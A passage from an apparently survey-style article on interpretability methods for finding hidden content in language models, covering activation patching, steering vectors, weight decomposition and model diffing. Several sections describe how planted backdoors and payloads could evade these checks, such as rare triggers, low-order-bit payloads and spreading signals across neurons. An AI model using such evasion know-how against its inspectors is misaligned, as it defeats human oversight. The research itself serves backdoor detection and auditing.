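Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using a task called indirect object identification. Given a text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model usually continues with Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names into the residual stream, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the right name. The feed-forward layer in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

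Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in that layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They wanted the patch to make the model score John above Mary, as if the names had come in the opposite order. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. This difference is about 3.5 on average, or odds of 33 to 1 in favor of Mary.

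| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Predictions that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of this direction outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Part of this direction in the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

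Patching all 3,072 activations slightly strengthened the preference for Mary, while patching a single direction cut it almost in half. Removing the null-space part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, even though this part cannot affect the output by itself. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture calculated to give the strongest effect.

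They also repeated the search with a feed-forward layer whose weights were random. They kept the real layer and added to its output any change that a patch caused in the random one. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than before. Random weights contain nothing the model learned about names, so a successful patch is poor evidence that training stored something in the layer.

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts. A method called ROME edits a fact, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, by changing a layer's output matrix from $W$ to $W+ab^{\mathsf T}$. It works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced these edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the direction's null-space part, the edits stopped working.

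### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations also vary in the null space, so a direction that correctly describes the network will usually have a component there. They would treat well-supported cases as discoveries about the network's latent causal structure.

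Their main example is the third hidden number in the small network above, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so a test that removes the null-space part would reject the correct direction. But they use the remainder at its own length, about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaled to length 1, the remainder keeps the whole effect. The remainder of the illusory direction does too, because a network with a single output has only one direction perpendicular to the null space. The test therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network, but in GPT-2 Small the space perpendicular to the null space has 768 dimensions.

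A stronger argument for their side comes from Makelov and colleagues' own appendix. If we rotate the coordinates of the three hidden numbers, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ can become the axis that carries the signal, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant. The function gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates. Makelov and colleagues answer that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activations of a feed-forward layer with the residual stream that bypasses it, although the two have different roles. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether an explanation has to respect the boundaries between a network's components.

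Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. Patching changed only 4.2% of predictions, and they got a similar figure when they repeated the search. They point out that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can exaggerate a small change, since the difference halves when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. The change here was larger, because cutting an average difference of 3.5 by 46.7% reduces the odds from 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the prediction.

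A stronger objection applies to a separate experiment on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not generalize to other facts. In the experiment on names, by contrast, they tested with new names and sentence templates.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask when patching part of the activations can change the output more than patching all of them. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction. This holds exactly in the small network because it is linear. Patching along the sum of the first two numbers raises the output by 4, patching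 along their difference lowers it by 4, and patching the third number raises it by 4. These effects add up to an increase of 4, the same as patching everything.

For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have is, to first order,

$$\tfrac12\bigl(g\cdot\Delta+\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activation vectors and $g$ is the gradient of the output. In the small network, $\Delta=(4,0,4)$ and $g=(0,2,1)$, so the maximum is about 8.3. Some direction would thus raise the output from 1 to 9.3, although replacing the whole input gives only 5. A training method that rewards larger effects tends toward such directions.

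Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. They first patched the last activation vector before the output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With its usual training loss, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3. When they changed the loss to train DAS to match the whole-vector effect, it typically came within 3%. So most of the excess came from the usual loss.

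In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-vector patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Keeping the attention weights fixed removed 58% of DAS's excess over whole-vector patching, so much of the excess arose because the patch altered attention.

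Tanyel and Ayvaz do not take a side on whether "illusion" is the right word. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector next to the effect of patching any learned direction. If patching the whole vector at a location has no effect, they recommend not treating a learned direction's effect there as evidence that the network uses that location. GPT-2's feed-forward layer fails this check because patching its whole vector has an effect of −8%. But a direction is not necessarily illusory just because it has a larger effect than the whole vector, since this is also true of the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

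This check is suited to claims about ordinary behavior. It copies activations only from normal inputs, so a backdoor that needs a trigger would also show no effect. An inspector who dismissed every learned effect that failed the check could dismiss a real backdoor along with the artifacts.

### Why steering vectors are not unique

Researchers often compute a steering vector $v$ by averaging the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, such as formal and informal ones. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activations, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the scores by about $\alpha Jv$. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that for any $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$,

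$$J(v+v_0)=Jv.$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to a steering vector therefore gives another vector that steers equally well, to first order. So successful steering cannot show that the model represents formality along that vector's direction.

In the small network, adding any of (0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) or (5, 1, 0) to the hidden numbers raises the output by 2. But if we use these vectors as probes, their dot products with $(x, 0, x)$ are $2x$, 0 and $5x$. A vector that works well for steering can therefore be useless for monitoring.

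The argument holds only if some $v_0$ has no effect on any prompt. Models with LayerNorm have at least one such direction, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which cancels any constant added to all coordinates. Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm and lack this guarantee. Exact examples may be rare in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that the matrices of all later components in GPT-2 Small send to zero, and found none after layer 8. Directions with a weak effect could still make steering vectors ambiguous in practice.

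The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to their steering vectors, classifiers' average ratings of the generated text changed by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. But similar additions clearly changed the next-token scores in the test described earlier, so the classifiers may not have detected the difference.

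In another test, two methods of extracting a sentiment vector for Llama gave vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54. Their effects on the ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. The small difference could also mean that neither vector changed the ratings much. Comparing both with unsteered text would help distinguish these explanations.

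### Using interventions to search for hidden pathways

If interventions can activate unused pathways, an inspector might use them to find planted ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, provide some evidence on this, although they mainly wanted to know when interventions mislead researchers. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Each pathway starts with a unit that computes

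$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot z-b),$$

where $z$ is the normalized input to a feed-forward layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot z$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of them. Recording activations on the benchmark would therefore never show the pathway at work.

DAS found the pathways anyway. In one task, the models had to choose between "he" and "she". When the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, they supplied more than half of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful interventions.

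An inspector would still have to recognize which successes depended on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen tested detectors by how often they rank a success that used a hidden pathway above a genuine one, where guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance between the patched activations and their nearest natural neighbors scored only 0.21 to 0.46, so successes that used hidden pathways tended to look more natural than genuine ones. A better detector restricts each later neuron to its range on normal inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons.

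This detector is easier to evade if the attacker spreads the signal over many neurons and keeps each neuron's activation within its normal range. The detector's scores then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Looking for unusual combinations of activations raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but Qwen2.5-7B's score on the pronoun task remained at 0.48.

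The rate of false alarms also seems to depend on the model. At most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual neurons in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with about 30% in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B for one kind of search on a grammar task. An inspector would need to know a model's usual rate before treating a high rate as suspicious.

Finding a real backdoor would probably be harder than finding these pathways. The planted units switched on just beyond the range of the benchmark prompts, and half of them were built to push toward an answer the search might reward. An inspector looking for an unknown backdoor would not know which answer to reward. This is one reason to examine the weights themselves.

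## Decomposing the weights themselves

Content that does not appear in recorded activations must still be in the weights. Inert directions make the weights hard to read directly, so researchers have tried two approaches. One changes the coordinates to eliminate these directions, and the other splits the weights into parts to see which ones are necessary for each input. Both aim to explain a network's normal behavior, which limits how well they can reveal unusual behavior.

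### Coordinates that leave out inert directions

Bushnaq and colleagues designed the interaction basis, a set of coordinates for each layer that omits activation directions that a dataset never uses and those that later layers ignore. It starts from two matrices averaged over the dataset:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_x a(x)\,a(x)^{\mathsf T},\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_x\sum_k \nabla_a f_k(x)\,\nabla_a f_k(x)^{\mathsf T}.$$

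$G$ shows which directions the activations $a(x)$ use, and $M$ shows which ones affect the outputs $f_k$. The method first switches to the eigenvectors of $G$, drops those with eigenvalue zero and rescales the rest to equal size. It then switches to the eigenvectors of $M$, expressed in the new coordinates, drops those with eigenvalue zero and scales the rest by their effect on the output. Applying an invertible matrix to the layer's activations and undoing it in the next weight matrix leaves the final coordinates unchanged, apart from possible sign flips, as long as $M$ has no repeated eigenvalues.

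In the toy network, the gradient of the output with respect to the two neurons is (2, 3) on all positive inputs. $M$ therefore has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the two neurons reduce to one coordinate, $2h_1+3h_2$, which is the output itself. The versions with swapped or rescaled neurons give the same coordinate, so those edits correctly have no effect on it.

Unfortunately, the backdoor with $t=5$ disappears too. On data with $x_1=x_2$, the first step removes the direction (1, −1), after which the original and backdoored networks look identical.

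Bushnaq and colleagues treat $G$ and $M$ separately by assuming that activations and gradients vary independently and that each layer can be handled by itself. K-FAC, the curvature estimate mentioned earlier, relies on similar assumptions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* uses K-FAC to divide weight matrices into rank-one pieces, each the outer product of a gradient direction and an activation direction. The curvature of each piece is an average over the dataset, so a piece that matters only on a very rare trigger would rank near the bottom, among pieces that do nothing.

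### How well the interaction basis worked

A follow-up paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), tested a version that needs less compute and uses gradients to the next layer instead of the final output. It compared this version with principal component analysis, which doesn't account for whether later layers use a direction.

The new basis did best on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In each layer it had a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while principal component analysis spread the distinction over several. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct group raised one network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the interpretation was right. Interactions between layers were also sparser in all five networks.

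Across five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, principal component analysis kept about 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layer, while the local interaction basis kept 3. But the directions found by the local interaction basis were not clearly easier to interpret, and interactions across the feed-forward layer were sparser in only three of the five models.

The method helped little with language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others the team examined had no clear meaning. Principal component analysis gave very similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method was not applicable to large language models in its current form.

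One likely reason is that the basis never has more directions than the layer has dimensions. Language models may represent more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Later methods therefore allow more parts than dimensions.

### From whole parameter vectors to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes a network's full list of weights as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue along one direction in weight space, even if that direction involves neurons in several layers. Removing that component should not change the output on inputs that don't need the fact.

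APD trains the components to meet three requirements. First, they must add up to the original weights. Second, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the output on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for that input, keeps the top $k$ and trains them to match the original output. Third, each component should involve few layers and have low rank, which a penalty encourages. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors.

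The method was impractical for larger networks. Storing a hundred components takes a hundred times the memory of the network, gradient-based estimates of what matters can be wrong, and the results depended heavily on $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, so a subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. SPD replaces $k$ and the gradients with small networks that learn to predict how far each subcomponent can be reduced on a given input without changing the output. It checks these predictions by shrinking the supposedly unneeded subcomponents by random amounts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder models on which APD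 struggled.

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that copies repeated patterns and found subcomponents for "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 Small.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

The first application to every layer of a language model came from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

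$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}+\Delta.$$

Each subcomponent reads the activations along $v_c$ and writes its result along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents don't reproduce, and unlike them, it can have any rank.

A separate transformer looks at all of the model's hidden activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. VPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

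$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

If a subcomponent's importance is 1, its mask must be 1. If the importance is 0.4, the mask can take any value from 0.4 to 1, and if the importance is 0, the subcomponent can be removed completely. VPD sets the importance of $\Delta$ to zero by definition, so the model is supposed to work with any fraction of $\Delta$ present.

The output should stay the same for every allowed combination of masks, not only when all the unimportant components are removed at once. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of a bad decomposition that would pass the weaker test. For each training input, one could invent a component that reproduces the model's output on that input alone, then put the rest of the weights into a leftover component with zero importance everywhere. Removing all the unimportant components would give the right output each time, even though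 the components would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Leaving some of the unimportant components on would make the output wrong, revealing that the decomposition is bad.

VPD cannot try every combination, so it samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for especially damaging ones. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalizes |
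|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under masks chosen to do damage |
| Importance minimality | High importance values, through the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
| Delta size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ |

The adversarial and frequency losses are the main additions to SPD. The frequency loss is meant to split up subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. A subcomponent with importance 1 at $N$ positions in a batch gets a penalty proportional to $N\log_2(1+N)$. The penalty is 9,967 units for one subcomponent used at 1,000 positions and 8,969 units in total for two used at 500 positions each, so splitting lowers it slightly.

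### What VPD found in a small language model

The test model had four layers and 67 million weights. VPD split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. Each position used an average of 205 of these live subcomponents, or about 2%.

Many subcomponents had recognizable roles. For instance, two in the second layer's attention work together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing the direction along which one subcomponent writes.

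To measure how much of the model the decomposition captured, they compared the decomposed model's prediction loss with the original model's training curve. A decomposed model that matched the original's loss halfway through training would have recovered 50% of the pretraining compute. All the decomposed versions in the table leave out $\Delta$.

| Version | Prediction loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
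| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Leaving out $\Delta$ raises the loss by only about 0.01, but training improves a model so slowly near the end that this increase corresponds to 18% of the training compute. $\Delta$ therefore contains something the model uses, even though its assigned importance is zero. Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, so the probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth on average.

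The adversarial test is harsher, and it shows that parts with low importance are not reliably inert. It alters only $\Delta$ and the parts of subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded, and it applies the same pattern of changes to every text in a batch of 128. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 per token, so if these figures are per-token averages, the 160- and 320-step searches made the model far worse than uniform guessing.

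Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many unused circuits each add a little noise to the output, and the noise mostly cancels. An adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, so that the positive noise accumulates. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging by the removals people would want to make in practice.

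### Larger models

VPD may not work on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated another. Random guessing would score 0.2. They also removed selected components to change a chosen feature of the activations, and measured how well this confined the change to that feature, compared with removing random components.

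| Model | Odd text out: VPD | Odd text out: ASPD | Precision relative to random removal: VPD | Precision relative to random removal: ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were about as hard to interpret as random groups of texts. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD, because Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights on all three models, and VPD's developers say the importance penalty usually needs tuning for each model. Still, raising the importance threshold for counting a component as active did not fix VPD's low scores on the larger models.

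ASPD ties each weight component to a feature of the activations and switches the component on only when that feature is active. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output on real data, and drops the requirement that they add up to the original weights. That requirement seems to have hurt interpretability in some of the tests, but it is useful for inspection because it makes the components account for all of the weights. Without it, ASPD learns only from activations and, like other activation-based methods, can miss weight directions that don't affect the output on that data.

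### Where hidden content would end up

There seems to be no published test of parameter decomposition on a model with planted content. The losses do allow some inferences about where VPD would put it, and the toy backdoor is again a useful case. The edit with $t=5$ adds one rank-one piece to the first weight matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&-5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

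This piece reads $x_1-x_2$, which is 0 on the usual data, so VPD can remove any fraction of it without changing the output. VPD could put the piece into $\Delta$, although the penalty on $\Delta$ discourages this, or make it a separate subcomponent that looks dead.

The worst outcome for an inspector would be a subcomponent that merges the planted piece with a normal one. A single subcomponent that reads along (6, −5) matches the original first neuron on every usual input and would look active and ordinary. None of the five losses favors a separate dead subcomponent over this merged one. The two pieces can merge only if they share a reading or writing direction, so a backdoor with its own neurons would be less likely to be hidden this way.

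A trigger that sometimes occurs in the data could give its subcomponent some importance. But a subcomponent with importance 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere counts as dead if the trigger appears at fewer than one position in a million. VPD trained on about 13 billion positions, so a trigger at one position in ten million would have appeared roughly 1,300 times. That might be enough for VPD to isolate the mechanism and then classify it as dead. An attacker can make sure the trigger never appears by choosing a long random one.

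Other kinds of hidden content would leave different traces:

- **A payload in the order of the neurons** would probably leave none. Reordering a model's neurons reorders the entries of $u_c$ and $v_c$ in the same way, and $\Delta$ is no larger than before.
- **A payload in the low-order bits** adds tiny changes to every weight. The subcomponents have little reason to reproduce them, so much of it would probably stay in $\Delta$ and look like rounding noise.
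- **A keyed configuration** might show up as many subcomponents with low importance, but VPD would analyze them in their public positions and could not show what they do after the key moves them.
- **Anything in the embedding matrix** would escape entirely, because VPD did not decompose it. In the test model, the embeddings hold about 39 million of the 67 million weights. The watermark that Guo and colleagues built from query-key products is in this matrix.

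Even so, VPD gives an inspector search directions that recorded activations cannot. A dead subcomponent still reads along a direction $v_c$, and an inspector could search for inputs that make $v_c\cdot a$ large. In the toy network, a separate subcomponent reading along (1, −1) would lead directly to inputs such as (1, 0). An inspector could do the same with $\Delta$ after splitting it into rank-one pieces, although nothing in the training encourages those pieces to be meaningful.

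The main difficulty would again be false alarms, since clean models can also have a large remainder or strong dead subcomponents. A first experiment looks feasible because the Tiered Language Model *TLM-70M* has a public key and is about the size of the model that VPD decomposed.

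## Comparing the weights of two versions of a model

An inspector with a single model cannot tell which of its unusual parts someone planted and which arose in ordinary training. Many inspectors also have an earlier version, because developers often make new models by fine-tuning public ones. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a weight diff, which contains every change between the two versions. Model diffing means finding out what those changes do.

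### Why the size of a weight diff means little

The simplest comparison is the norm of the weight diff, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Swapping the toy network's two neurons changes all four entries of $W_1$ by 1 and turns $W_2$ from (2, 3) into (3, 2). The norm is $\sqrt{4+2}\approx 2.45$, but the network still computes the same function. The null edit with $t=0.1$ changes the first row of $W_1$ from (1, 0) to (1.1, −0.1). Its norm is only $\sqrt{0.02}\approx 0.14$, but it raises the output on (1, 0) from 2 to 2.2.

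| Change to the toy network | Norm of the weight diff | Change in output on (1, 1) | Change in output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale the first neuron by 10 | 9.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the first row, $t=0.1$ | 0.14 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Edit the first row, $t=5$ | 7.07 | 0 | 10 |
| Set the last bit of all six weights to 1, in bfloat16 | 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The change to the last bits has the smallest norm, yet it is the only one that affects the output on the usual data.

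The direction of the change can be just as misleading. The swap and the edit with $t=0.1$ change $W_1$ by

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both changes read $x_1-x_2$, so an inspector who looked only at the reading direction could not tell them apart.

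Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning favors reordering neurons, so unless someone has disguised the model, the weight diff consists mostly of what the model learned during fine-tuning. Researchers have developed several ways to interpret this diff.

### Singular vectors as monitors

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the change in a weight matrix into rank-one pieces with the singular value decomposition,

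$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

Each piece reads the pattern $v_i$ from the layer's activations and writes along $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The method covers the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down matrix. Keeping the 20 strongest writing directions from each matrix gives 40 per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers.

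While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between every token's activations and each direction. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest values so far, flags any text with a value outside this range, and widens the range to include that value. If normal texts arrive in random order, the $n$-th text sets a new maximum for a given direction with probability $1/n$, and a new minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 texts.

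Tests of the monitor used models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Some of the models were trained with LoRA (which learns only low-rank changes to the weights), some by fine-tuning all the weights, and some by reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback.

| Training method | Models | Triggered answers flagged | False positives on ordinary chats | False positives on MMLU |
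|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| All weights | 45 | 93.3–100%, by trigger type | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Poisoned feedback | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

These results are strong, especially since the monitor needed no examples of triggered prompts. A simpler monitor, based on the size of the activation difference between the two versions, caught 11.5% to 97.4% of triggered prompts on the five models with poisoned feedback, at a false-positive rate of 2%.

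The monitor did poorly in only one test, where it missed a third of the triggered answers. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary chats, which had probably already widened the normal range. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words, but an attacker could choose common ones.

The monitor can catch a backdoor only when someone triggers it. To audit models before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three public models and looked at the texts with the most extreme values for each direction. They found several undocumented emphases, such as prompts for the image generator Midjourney, but this method would miss a backdoor whose trigger did not appear in the chats. The strongest directions also reflected the training data unevenly. In OLMo, mathematics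 made up 5% to 8% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled but only 1.5% of the directions. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the examples, but no direction matched it.

### Average activation differences

Activations reflect the combined effect of many weight changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions of a model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. For each position $j$, they average the difference between the two versions' activations in the middle layer:

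$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_x\bigl(h_j^{\text{new}}(x)-h_j^{\text{old}}(x)\bigr).$$

The Activation Difference Lens translates this average into words. One way is to multiply it by the model's final output matrix, which gives a score for every token. Another is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which word comes out. Adding the average to the activations while the new model writes also pushes the text toward the subject of the fine-tuning.

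The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts, and others had learned to give bad advice, play a word-guessing game or favor cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model. An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both versions identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the results, an agent with 50 prompts identified it for only 39%. Every model had a planted subject, so the test can't measure the false-positive rate.

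The trace seems to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by shifting all its activations toward baking. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, all three models they checked got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

An attacker can weaken the trace by using more varied training data. When unrelated text made up half of the data, no agent averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training a model for general chat left little or no trace. But mixing in other text also weakened the false beliefs, most clearly in one Llama model.

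### Differences in output scores

The next method needs only the scores that each version gives to every possible next token. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the old version's score for token $v$ from the new one's after each piece of text $x$:

$$\Delta_v(x)=\ell_v^{\text{new}}(x)-\ell_v^{\text{old}}(x).$$

By default, they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position they pick the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most, then rank all tokens by how often they were picked. A variant groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together, which can separate several subjects. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, it produced one group of baking words and another of programming words.

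The method can detect changes too small to affect the text a model writes. It gave more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues used a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (systems that score answers during training) and then to conceal them. The top tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One belief was about the programming language Kotlin, and "Kotlin" was among the 100 most raised tokens at 14.9% of positions. If 100 tokens were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, they would include it at only 0.1% of positions. But common words also appeared often, with "for" at 7.7% of positions, so an auditor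 has to pick out the meaningful words from a noisy list.

The choice of text also matters. A belief about color words in Spanish answers became visible when the researchers used multilingual text. They also knew the 52 beliefs when they interpreted the tokens. An auditor who found "chocolate" near the top would still have to work out that the model believes reward models favor recipes with chocolate. The researchers do not report a false-positive rate.

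### Adapters that describe a weight diff

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a fine-tuned model to describe its own changes. They first fine-tune many copies $M_i$ of one base model, each with a known change that answers a question $q_i$ with $y_i$. They then train a single adapter $A$ that makes any of these copies give the right answer, by minimizing

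$$-\frac1n\sum_i \log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q_i),$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is the copy with the adapter added to its weights. They call this Diff Interpretation Tuning.

In the main test, each copy had a different hidden topic, such as basketball, which it brought up only if the prompt began with a certain code. The adapter was trained on 4,660 copies, and 100 others were then asked what topic they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. A separate model that saw the copies' answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, so the adapter could reveal topics that those questions did not bring out. It did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which it had not encountered in training.

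Goel and colleagues trained the adapters to output the trigger, the three digits that unlocked the topic. The adapters got none of 100 right for any of the five base models tested, about what random guessing would achieve. One likely reason is that finding an input that passes a check can be much harder than finding what the model does afterward, as it is in cryptographic backdoors.

An adapter also works only for the kind of change it has learned to describe. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on copies trained on news stories, compared with 1.00 without it. Every copy in its training set had a hidden topic, so the adapter would probably name a topic for a clean model too, but the test included no clean models.

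### A comparison on the same backdoors

These tests used different models and measures, so their results are not directly comparable. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, but they did not test trained adapters.

The researchers planted five backdoors, one of them in two ways. They also trained a concealed version of each by penalizing the model whenever it gave certain telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger.

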